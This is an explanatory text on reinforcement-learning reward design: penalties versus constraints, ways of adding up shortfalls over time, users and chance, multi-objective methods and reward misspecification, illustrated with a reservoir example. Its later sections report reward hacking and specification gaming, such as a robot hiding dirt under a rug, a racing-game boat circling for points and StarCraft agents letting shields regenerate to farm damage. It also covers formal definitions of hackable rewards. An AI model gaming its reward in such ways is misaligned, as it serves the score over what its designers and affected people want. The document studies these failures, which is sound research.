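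Milosevic and colleagues tested a similar algorithm on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average final cost exceeded the limit on four of them. A variant designed to damp the swings exceeded it on three, and their own method, which uses a linear penalty on the average cost, exceeded it on two. Dey and colleagues got better results from the Lagrangian version of PPO, which exceeded the same limit on only two of their eight tasks. Their own method, which starts penalizing the policy slightly before it reaches the limit, did best overall in their tests. When Milosevic and colleagues ran that method, its costs were too high to fit on the chart. Results like these depend heavily on the implementation, so one benchmark table is weak evidence for choosing a method.

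A method whose penalty weight never changes is a fixed penalty, even if it is called constrained. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot that could hide dirt under a rug instead of throwing it away. The "constrained" robot received a constant penalty of 2 for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it. It delivered two of four units, while the robot without the penalty delivered none. But the penalized robot also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which Osei describes only for this version. The results come from one final run of each robot on one layout, so they can't show how much the penalty helped. They also don't compare penalties with constraints.

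### The argument for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their argument is about deep learning in general.

A penalty and a constraint can have different solutions. In one example, the aim is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best choice is x = π/6, where the cosine is 0.87. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead does not give this answer for any weight c. If c is below 1, the best x is π/2, where the sine is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the best x is 0, which keeps the limit but raises the cosine to 1.

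This premise covers only penalties that apply from the first unit of the quantity. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that start at the limit, as the river's does. In the example, a penalty of c × max(0, sin x − 0.5) does give π/6, provided c exceeds 1.73. The shadow price is only 0.58, so here too a weight above the shadow price isn't enough. At a weight of 1, the objective plus the penalty is 0.5 at π/2, where the violation is large, which is better than the 0.87 at π/6.

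Finding a penalty weight that works can take many training runs, because the weight only sets how violations trade off against the main objective. With a limit, the designer specifies the desired result directly. In one example, a neural network had to have at least half of its connections removed. It took seven runs to find a suitable penalty weight, while a constrained method can meet this requirement in one.

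In another experiment, a classifier had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of that target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight.

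**A penalty lets a controller break a requirement when the benefit is large enough.** A designer can weaken the requirement by lowering the penalty's weight, which looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change in the limit. In the running example, the penalty for leaving the river below its legal minimum of 2 units is a fixed 20, whatever the size of the violation. When the farmers are x units short, diverting both of the river's units to them reduces the penalty for their shortfall by 4x − 4, so the controller gains from it only at shortfalls above 6. If a designer cut the fixed penalty to 12, the controller would gain at shortfalls above 4, even though the legal minimum would still be 2 units.

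The third premise seems the strongest for reservoirs and similar systems, because it holds even if the designer finds a perfect weight. The heating study gives some support to the second premise, because the tuned weight did worse on new buildings, although a much larger weight avoided the problem.

Ramirez and colleagues also consider two objections to constrained training. It can be hard to get right, and the ordinary Lagrangian method fails to converge on their cosine example unless the designer damps the changes in the weight. A policy that stays within a limit in training may violate it on new data. They reply that penalties have the same difficulty with new data, and that solving the right problem is worth some extra effort.

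### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties suit preferences. For a designer who trusts the score, the heating study by Chen and colleagues shows when a penalty works better than a hard constraint. They recalculated the results of their model-based controllers with lower comfort weights. At a weight of 0.2, the hard constraint was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06, below the shadow price of 0.15, the best penalty was 1.8% better, and at 0.006 it was 28% better. If people value perfect comfort at less than it costs, a controller should let the temperature drift a little. This reasoning doesn't apply to a legal minimum, which an operator has no right to weigh against the electricity bill.

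A penalty also works when the limit cannot be met. On a cold Monday morning, no heating system can bring a building into its comfort band in five minutes. Similarly, the lake cannot release 2 units into the river if it has only 1 left to release. A hard constraint then rules out every action, and Wu and Braatz warn that a controller may return no decision. To avoid this, they use linear penalties, with larger weights on physical limits, such as a valve's range, than on limits chosen by users. Chen and colleagues gave their hard constraint a fallback rule that minimises the violation first and the cost second.

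A penalty needs no model, because the program only has to measure a violation after it happens, whereas projection requires predicting the violation for every possible action. The Lagrangian method also needs no model, but the designer has to choose a budget and a step size.

### What an average constraint allows

A constraint on average cost can allow individual episodes to go far over budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. When the policy is a neural network, Lagrangian training doesn't guarantee that even the average stays within budget.

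Quiet days can offset a severe breach within one episode as well. Under a budget of 5 units a year, a policy could leave the river completely dry for two weeks, using 4 units, and comply for the other fifty weeks. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this problem in cases where low costs early in a run offset high costs later. To prevent this, it applies the requirement again from each later point, as if the process were starting afresh.

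A budget of zero would close the gap in principle, because violations are never negative and their average can be zero only if there are none. But a reservoir with uncertain inflows may have no policy that achieves this, and the Lagrangian weight would then keep rising as long as training continued.

Other methods restrict individual steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets a separate limit for each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the overall budget but sets a limit for each action based on the remaining budget and time.

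*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the highest cost in a run. That rules out the dry riverbed if the limit is below 2 units. But a peak limit of 1 unit treats a river that is 1 unit short for one week the same as one that is 1 unit short all year.

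## Adding up shortfalls over time, users and chance

Like breaches of a limit, shortfalls can be long and mild or short and severe. A season contains many of them, spread over weeks, users and kinds of weather, and the designer has to combine them into one number. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them gives a different result from adding them before squaring, and each order implies a different view of what does harm.

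### Over time

Suppose that over three weeks the farmers go short by 2, 2 and 2 units under one policy, and by 6, 0 and 0 under another. Squaring each week's shortfall and adding the results gives penalties of 12 and 36. Squaring the season's total gives 36 for both.

Squaring each week's shortfall makes sense if a bad week does lasting damage and a mild one does little, as with vegetables that wilt. Squaring the total shortfall makes sense if the farmers have ponds of their own and can move water between weeks, because then only the total matters. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use car collisions as an example of the first case, because injuries rise steeply with the force of an impact and many light knocks don't add up to one severe crash. A toxic substance can fit both cases, since one large dose may poison a worker and small doses may build up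 over months.

The length of the time step matters for the same reason. If the farmers are 1 unit short every day for a week, squaring each day's shortage and adding the results gives 7, while squaring the week's total gives 49. If all 7 units of shortage fall on one day, both methods give 49. A designer who switches from weekly to daily decisions without changing the formula therefore gives the policy a new incentive to spread shortages within the week. The switch also shrinks the penalty for an evenly spread shortage relative to the other terms in the reward.

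Squaring the season's total shortfall makes training harder, because the penalty for one more missing unit depends on how much the farmers have already missed. The state must therefore include the running total, just as it must include a counter when a limit allows a few violations. Hayes and colleagues explain that without this total, the critic's usual step-by-step method doesn't work. Ordinary reinforcement learning squares each step's shortfall by default, which is convenient but may not match how the harm builds up.

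### Over users

Suppose two users share a shortage of 11 units, and one needs 10 units while the other needs 100. The best division of the shortage is the one at which moving a little of it from one user to the other no longer lowers the penalty. That division depends on how the formula treats need.

| Penalty to be minimised | Small user's loss | Large user's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 5.5 (55%) | 5.5 (5.5%) |
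| Sum of squared shortfalls, each divided by need | 1 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Sum of squared percentages | 0.11 (1.1%) | 10.89 (10.9%) |

The first formula reflects the idea that everyone should give up the same amount of water, which is hard on the small user, who loses more than half. The second shares the shortage in proportion to need. The third counts a percentage point of shortfall equally for every user. Sparing the small user one percentage point takes only 0.1 units of water, which is a tenth of a point for the large user, so this formula protects the small user almost fully. This may be right if the small user is a family farm and the large one a company, but it looks worse if the large user is a city.

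The results also depend on what counts as one user. Suppose the large user is a cooperative of ten farms that need 10 units each. If the designer lists the farms separately, there are 11 equal users, and each loses 1 unit under all three formulas. If the designer lists them as a single user, the ten farms together lose 5.5 units under the first formula, 10 under the second and 10.89 under the third. Registering jointly would therefore nearly halve their loss under the first formula. Only the second formula gives the same result either way, which is a good argument for using it where the boundaries between users are purely administrative.

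If the designer adds the users' shortfalls first and squares the total, the penalty is 121 however the shortage is divided, even if the small user gets nothing. Zanutto and colleagues use a combined deficit of this kind for Lake Como, where the downstream users include four agricultural districts and eight hydropower plants. Someone else therefore has to decide how to divide a shortage among them.

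A formula without squared terms can favour one user completely. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026), a system for controlling networks of reservoirs, adds up the share of demand met at each reservoir, capping each share at 1. If the two users in the example shared water under this formula, each missing unit would lower the total by 0.1 if the small user lost it and by 0.01 if the large one did. The large user would therefore bear the whole shortage until it had no water left.

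Hayes and colleagues describe *Lorenz dominance*, a way to compare divisions without settling on one formula. Users are ranked from worst off to best off, and their outcomes are added up in that order. One division dominates another if its running totals are never lower and at least one is higher. If outcomes are measured as the percentage of need met, the proportional division has running totals of 90 and 180, while equal losses give 45 and 139.5, so the proportional division dominates. If outcomes are instead measured in units of water lost, the worst-off user loses 5.5 under equal losses and 10 under the proportional division, and the total is 11 in both cases, so equal losses dominate. Stakeholders therefore have to agree on what to measure before the test can help them.

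*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) mentions the *Nash social welfare* function as one non-linear score for fairness. The function avoids this difficulty because it multiplies the users' benefits, which gives the same ranking whether they are measured in units or percentages. In this example, though, the product is highest when the large user bears the entire shortage (10 × 89 = 890, against 9 × 90 = 810 for the proportional division).

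### Over chance

Shortfalls also have to be combined over years that may or may not happen. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies on several rewards at once, distinguishes two ways of doing this:

- *Expected scalarised returns* scores each complete run and then averages the scores.
- *Scalarised expected returns* averages the outcomes of the runs and then scores the average.

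The table compares them with the default of scoring each step, for three policies in a climate where dry and wet years are equally likely. All three policies leave the farmers an average of 6 units short per season.

| Weekly shortfalls | Square each week | Square each season's total, then average | Average the season totals, then square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2, 2, 2 every year | 12 | 36 | 36 |
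| B: 6, 0, 0 every year | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| C: 4, 4, 4 in dry years, none in wet years | 24 | 72 | 36 |

Policy C beats B if the designer squares each week's shortfall, loses to B if the designer squares each season's, and ties with both other policies if the designer squares the average. With a linear penalty, every entry would be 6. As *AETDICE* (2026) notes, applying a linear score before averaging gives the same result as applying it after.

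Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so only the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey must be scored separately. Similarly, a farmer who would go bankrupt after one very dry season needs each season scored separately, whereas an insurer that covers many farms over many years may care only about the average.

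Mertens and colleagues tested the three orders on a simulated workplace where three people share three toxic jobs for 30 days. The dose depends on the job and the worker's skill, and the score falls steeply around 25 units a day or 400 a month. Scoring each day kept the workers in the jobs that matched their skill. In that arrangement, the most experienced worker gets about 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold, but about 525 a month, above the monthly one. Scoring each month led to a rotation that held everyone near 400 units a month, with some days above the daily threshold. Scoring the average month protected the two experienced workers at the expense of the least experienced one.

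The shape of the score helps explain that last result. The curve is nearly flat at high doses, so once a worker is at 800 units a month, more exposure barely changes the score. Concentrating the harm on one person then improves the total, whereas a squared penalty would discourage this. Mertens and colleagues also multiplied all three scores together to cover every timescale, and the resulting policy gave the least experienced worker the worst job even more often. They used a different training method for each score and only three runs per method, so some of the differences may come from the methods.

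A *worst-case* objective uses only the worst outcome. By the squared season total, policy C's worst-case score is 144. It would still be 144 if dry years came once in a thousand years, although the expected score would then be about 0.14. Designers can also use a worst-case objective when they are uncertain about the simulator. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contrasts a weighted sum of a policy's returns under several models with its return under the worst of them. The worst case doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows them, but one unlikely scenario can determine the whole policy.

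### Rival framings of the Red River

In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) tested how much these choices matter for four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs generate electricity, supply water to farms in the delta and protect Hanoi, whose dikes are 13.4 metres high, from floods. Keeping the reservoirs full helps hydropower but leaves less room for floodwater. They searched for good operating policies under four framings of the problem, each with its own formulas for these aims.

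The worst-case framing was meant to be very cautious. It averaged a daily flood penalty over each of 50 simulated 20-year periods and scored the policy by the worst average. When the water level at Hanoi was above 11.25 metres, the penalty was a fourth-order polynomial, so it rose very steeply. A national flood committee had suggested the function, and stakeholders had supplied the alarm levels.

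The worst-first-percentile framing instead simulated 1,000 single years and took the highest water level in each. It scored the policy by the level that only 1% of years exceeded, known as the 100-year flood, and required this level to stay below the top of the dikes. The other two framings kept this flood objective but used averages for hydropower and shortages. One of them also included an objective to reduce year-to-year variation in hydropower.

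Quinn and colleagues then retested the policies on 100 times as much simulated weather. The worst-case flood scores became much worse, and some policies that had looked poor now ranked well. Several of the policies optimised for the worst case let the 100-year flood over the dikes. These policies did well on hydropower under every framing, so the framing meant to guard against floods had in effect favoured hydropower.

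The main reason is that the penalty is averaged over 20 years, so dry years can hide a catastrophe. Suppose the penalty is simplified to the fourth power of the height above the alarm level. One day at 3 metres above it, which would send water over Hanoi's dikes, adds 81 to the total. So do 81 days at 1 metre above, or about four a year for 20 years. Both therefore produce the same average penalty, even though the penalty rises very steeply with height.

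The percentile policies kept the 100-year flood below the dikes in both tests. They also scored well on the worst-case framing's flood penalty, but generated somewhat less hydropower. A compromise policy from the worst-case framing filled the largest reservoirs early and then had to spill water while smaller ones still had room. The corresponding percentile policy instead released water as the reservoirs filled. This often raised the river at Hanoi to the first alarm level of 6 metres, but it left more space for a big flood.

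Policies from the two framings that used averages protected less well against the 100-year flood in the retest than in the original search, which Quinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Minimising the variation in hydropower penalised good years as well as bad ones. The steadiest policies produced about as much power in an average year as the percentile policies did in a 1-in-100 bad year.

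The worst-case and percentile framings differ in several ways, including the length of the simulations, the shape of the flood penalty and the limit on the 100-year flood, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that consulting stakeholders about a formula is not enough, since experts had approved the flood penalty and only the comparison with other framings revealed its effects.

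### Keeping the objectives separate

A designer can train a set of policies and let stakeholders compare the results, instead of weighting the objectives in advance. The reward is then a list of numbers, such as one each for farmers, the shore and the river. A policy is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The efficient policies form the *Pareto front*.

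Hayes and colleagues argue that a designer who tunes a single reward by hand stops at the first acceptable policy without seeing the alternatives. Separate objectives also make decisions easier to explain. If a household robot with a single reward breaks a vase, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. With separate objectives, the owner might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and can then disagree with the estimate or the priority. If priorities change later, the operator can switch to another policy that has already been trained.

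*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for such methods based on the Nile, where Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia disagree over water. Each month for 20 simulated years, the controller sets how much water to release from four dams, including the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam and Egypt's High Aswan Dam. It observes the dams' storage levels and the calendar month. The four objectives are to reduce irrigation deficits in Egypt and in Sudan, keep the High Aswan reservoir high enough to generate power, and increase Ethiopia's hydropower.

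They compared three reinforcement learning algorithms with EMODPS, the evolutionary method that Quinn and colleagues used and Zanutto and colleagues extended. The main measure was *hypervolume*, the size of the region between a poor reference point and the outcomes the policies achieve. It grows when the policies get better or cover more trade-offs.

| Method | Policies found | Hypervolume (% of EMODPS) |
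|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 327 | 100 |
| GPI-LS | 41 | 68 |
| PCN | 51 | 10 |
| CAPQL | 9 | 1 |

(The paper's text gives 10–11% for CAPQL, but its figures work out at 1%.) The learning algorithms trained for 200,000 steps, or about 830 runs of 240 months. EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations, or 24 times as much simulated experience if each evaluation is one run. Osika and colleagues chose both numbers based on when the methods stopped improving, so more training might not have closed the gap. They name exploration and scaling to larger problems as the main difficulties for the learning algorithms.

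Even with separate objectives, designers must choose what to measure and how to add it up. Osika and colleagues mention that the Ethiopian dam could reduce flooding in Sudan, but none of their four objectives measures floods. Quinn and colleagues kept their objectives separate throughout, but the worst-case framing misled them because each objective had its own formula for adding up days and years.

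### Why a weighted sum can miss good policies

A simple way to look for the Pareto front is to train one policy for each of many sets of weights. This can miss efficient policies, however many weights the designer tries. Suppose there are three policies:

- Policy D costs the farmers nothing and the shore 10.
- Policy E costs the farmers 10 and the shore nothing.
- Policy F costs each of them 6.

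All three are efficient. With equal weights that add up to 1, D and E score 5 and F scores 6, where lower is better. Any other weights lower the score of either D or E and leave F at 6, so no weighted sum selects F, the compromise.

According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if policies may act at random, but may miss parts of it if policies must be deterministic. In the example, if a coin toss decides between D and E each year, each side loses 5 on average, which is better than F. But each year one side loses 10. If the designer squares each side's loss and adds the squares, the total is 100 every year for the coin toss and 72 for F. Whether F is worth having therefore depends on whether people care about their average loss or their loss in each year. Hayes and colleagues add that randomness is unacceptable for some decisions,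 such as when it creates a small chance of emptying a reservoir onto a town.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the problem in a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. Weighted sums with 11 sets of weights found only the two extremes of the game's ten efficient policies. *Chebyshev* scoring, which minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal outcome and would choose F above, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which looks for all the efficient policies in one run, found nine, but it could not handle a second, larger game. In that game weighted sums found 12 policies and Chebyshev scoring found 9, so a non-linear score does not guarantee finding more.

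### Someone still has to choose

The dam can follow only one policy from the set, and whoever chooses it has to weigh the farmers against the shore. Keeping the objectives separate only postpones this decision. Hayes and colleagues accept this, noting that when users select a policy themselves, their priorities remain implicit in the choice.

Postponing the decision still has advantages. A council can compare flood days and dry summers instead of penalty weights, which its members probably don't understand. The decision also moves from the engineer to people with the authority to make it. But 327 policies with four scores each are too many for most meetings, so someone has to shorten the list, and that person can influence the result.

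An implicit priority is also harder to challenge than a weight that anyone can read in a formula. The council can partly correct this by comparing its choice with the nearest alternative. If it picks a policy with two flood days a year over one with three, and this loses the farmers 5 more units of water a year, it has valued avoiding a flood day at 5 units or more. Designers can infer weights from such choices, and the farmers can say whether they think the trade-off is fair.

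## How a compact reward can diverge from what stakeholders want

A controller can fall short of what stakeholders want for two reasons. The reward function may misstate their objective, so that the highest-scoring policy is a bad one. Or the learned policy may fail to maximise the reward, as with the heating controller that never kept people reliably comfortable even though the fixed penalty was large enough.

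### Telling the two gaps apart

Suppose everyone around the lake prefers an experienced dam operator's policy to the learned one. If the operator's policy has a return of −300 over a year and the learned policy has −400, training has failed to find a policy that scores higher on the reward, and better training might help. If the learned policy instead has a return of −250, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and better training could make the learned policy worse for the people around the lake.

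Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define misspecification without reference to training. A proxy reward is *misspecified* in an environment if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the best available policy.

Training often falls short even on well-known test problems. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with PromptPO, which uses a language model to optimise policies. In simulated traffic and glucose control, PromptPO scored substantially higher than the best policy reinforcement learning found with the simulated experience it was allowed.

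Weak training can also hide a flawed reward, because nobody sees the flaw until a program is good enough to find the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J be a policy's expected return. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if the set of possible policies contains two, π and π′, for which

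J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such two policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much.

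Rounding can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (together worth 2.5) above the kitchen.

These simplifications are no longer safe once policies may act at random. Suppose the best policy has a return of 100 on both rewards and the worst has 0, while a third has 60 on the proxy and 40 on the true reward. Choosing between the best and the worst by coin toss before each run gives an average return of 50 on both rewards. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy raises the proxy return to 60 and lowers the true return to 40.

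Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two rewards gives every policy the same return, the two are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. This holds even for policies that depend only on the current state, and restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change it.

Skalse and colleagues state that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that they missed. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that scores them differently ranks them either as the true reward does or in the reverse order.

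Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too restrictive and start from a reference policy, such as the current operator's. Their definition has two parts:

- A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

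A reward that is the true reward with its sign reversed is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count it as a proxy, because nobody could mistake it for a measure of the aim.

The two definitions also disagree about mediocre results. Suppose the operator's policy has a true return of 70. Training on a correlated proxy produces a policy with a true return of 75, although another policy with a lower proxy score would have reached 90. The rewards are hackable in the 2022 sense because the proxy ranks the policy that returns 75 above the one that returns 90. No hacking has occurred in the later sense, because the learned policy has a higher true return than the operator's. If the operator's policy had returned 80, the same learned policy would count as reward hacking under the later definition.

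For a council deciding whether to replace its operator, the comparison with the present policy is more useful, though it is easy to pass if the present operator is bad. The 2022 definition is better as a guarantee, since an unhackable proxy is safe no matter how training proceeds. But almost no proxy qualifies, and their paper calls the definition "arguably too strict". A dishwashing reward would fail it, for example, because some unlikely policy could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice.

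### Three ways to get the reward wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort errors in reward functions into misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. The reservoir reward, −x² − 25y² − 20b, could contain all three.

**Misweighting** means that the reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the weight on overshoot should be 100 instead of 25. There is a 1 in 26 chance of a storm that would leave the lake 5 units above the flood mark. The manager can release z units early, which cuts the overshoot to 5 − z if the storm comes and leaves the farmers z units short if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

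(25/26)z² + (1/26)w(5 − z)²

Raising w from 25 to 100 increases the best early release from 2.5 units to 4 and reduces the flooding of the shore in a storm from 2.5 units to 1. Under the correct weight of 100, the expected penalty is 30 for the smaller release and 19 for the larger one.

In an **ontological error**, the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent something people care about. The formula penalises high lake levels, but residents care about flooded homes. Suppose a wall protects the town until the lake is more than 2 units above the mark, and at 3 units 200 homes flood. One week at 3 units has a penalty of 25 × 3² = 225. Three weeks at 2 units have a penalty of 3 × 25 × 2² = 300, so the reward favours flooding the homes. Changing the weight of 25 can't correct this, because the weight multiplies both penalties equally.

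**An error of scope** means that the reward measures the right thing over too small a part of time or space. Suppose the formula uses the lake's average level for the week. If the lake is 2 units below the mark for six days and 5 above it for one, the average is 1 below and the penalty is zero. A lake that stays half a unit above the mark all week has a penalty of 6.25. Scoring each day and averaging the penalties would give the week with the surge a larger penalty, about 89, than the steady week, which would still get 6.25.

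The categories overlap. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error, but one could equally call it misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero. The categories are most useful as a checklist, because someone who only adjusts weights will miss the other errors.

### Why more reward can mean a worse outcome

An error in the formula does not have to cause harm. The argument that it often will has four premises:

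1. The reward omits or misweighs something that matters.
2. It tracks the true objective over familiar behaviour, so designers trust it.
3. Training looks for high reward in unfamiliar behaviour too.
4. People's aims compete for limited resources.

If all four conditions hold, a policy can raise its reward by taking resources from whatever the formula leaves out, and beyond some point the loss can exceed the gain.

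#### The reward leaves something out

A short formula has to treat different outcomes as the same, as the fixed penalty in the river example does with small and large violations. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this loss of detail "compression" and start their account of reward hacking in language models with it.

The best objection is that many omissions are harmless, like leaving out the kitchen in the cleaning example. Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that the omitted details should matter less in total than any single detail the reward includes. The reservoir formula probably fails this test because it leaves out navigation and tourism, which may matter more to some towns than a small shortfall on the farms.

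Small errors can also add up over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives some credit for an intermediate stage on the way to a goal. In its main example, the agent receives M for reaching the goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If it receives M/20 for each step it waits at the intermediate stage, its best policy is to stay there and never pursue the goal.

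The reservoir has a similar problem because stored water matters only for the harvest it makes possible. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.2 a week for each unit in the lake. Releasing one unit when the farmers are 4 units short reduces the shortage penalty from 16 to 9, a gain of 7. Keeping that unit in the lake for a year earns 52 × 0.2 = 10.4. Without discounting, a policy would therefore hold the water back, even though the weekly bonus looks small next to the other terms.

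#### The reward works on familiar behaviour

Designers usually have a particular range of behaviour in mind when they write a reward. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow among ordinary drivers, because journeys are usually shorter on roads where cars move faster. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy in all five test environments they checked.

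Pan and colleagues found that harmful proxies can have a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so a designer cannot rely on that correlation to spot a bad proxy. They compared proxy and true returns over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and at its best proxy score. The correlation was usually lower after training but still high, and it was negative in only one of the four environments they checked.

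Such a correlation can arise from conditions the policy doesn't control. In a year of steady rain, the farmers do well and the reservoir reward is high under almost any policy, while a drought lowers both. The two scores therefore rise and fall together from year to year, but this doesn't show that a policy change that raises one will also raise the other.

#### Training leaves familiar ground

Search programs often find high scores in ways their designers did not anticipate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many from the researchers involved. In one well-known case, a learned policy for the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the policy's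 average score was 20% higher than human players'.

In another, researchers trained policies to fight battles in the game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate. The policies let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing those enemies.

A flood reward would have the same fault if it gave points for every unit by which the lake fell back towards the flood mark. A policy could score more by letting the lake rise and fall repeatedly than by keeping it low. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat race that a designer has to study the reward together with the environment, since the boat's loop depended on targets that reappear.

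A policy can also reach unfamiliar states through actions that look familiar. In the glucose experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Releasing an extra 0.2 units of water a week looks ordinary, but without extra inflow it lowers the lake by more than 10 units in a year.

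The correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives no assurance in states that the reference policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the true reward in those states could be arbitrarily low without contradicting the correlation measured elsewhere.

The strongest objection to treating unfamiliar behaviour as a danger is that it may be better. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game, its Move 37 broke the usual rules of good play and turned out to be brilliant. The same kind of search produced the boat's circles, but the boat's score left out finishing the race, whereas winning was the whole aim in Go. Unfamiliar behaviour is therefore a problem mainly when the reward is already incomplete.

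Reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies, so training may never find one that exploits a flaw in the reward. This protects people only while the training program remains weak, so it is a poor reason to leave a known flaw in place.

#### Aims compete

A missing reward term matters much more when serving one aim can harm another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove when such competition makes an incomplete reward harmful. In their model, people's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. A machine optimises a reward that rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others, until the reward approaches its highest feasible value.

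If the world settles in one state, every attribute the reward omits must end up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources for one the reward includes.

Two further conditions turn this neglect into serious harm:

- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
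- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, utility ends up at or below any given level if the ignored attribute's floor is low enough for that level. A guarantee this general requires the first condition. Without it, a machine can push at least one incomplete reward to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition if the attributes contribute separately to utility and resource use, each additional unit of an attribute requires at least some fixed positive amount of resource, and the utility gained per unit of resource never rises as an attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero.

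One example is a website that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. A reward that counts only revenue and engagement, equally, is highest when those two are 7.07 each and the others are zero, which gives a utility of 14.1. If the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, its utility is 16. Utility can rise for a while as the reward increases, but it falls to 14.1 by the time the reward reaches its maximum.

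The theorem applies only partly to the reservoir, because the farmers' term stops improving at 10 units. If the reward has no term for the river, a policy still gains nothing by taking the river's 2 units in a week with 12 to share. In a week with 8 units, the farmers' term improves with every unit, so the policy would leave the river dry. Penalizing the farmers' shortfall instead of rewarding every extra unit therefore limits the damage to dry weeks.

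The amount of water in the river also can't fall below zero. Whether the result is a disaster depends on how bad a dry river is, which the theorem doesn't determine. If a unit of water were always worth the same on the farms as in the river, moving water between them would never change the total value, so even completely neglecting the river would do no net harm.

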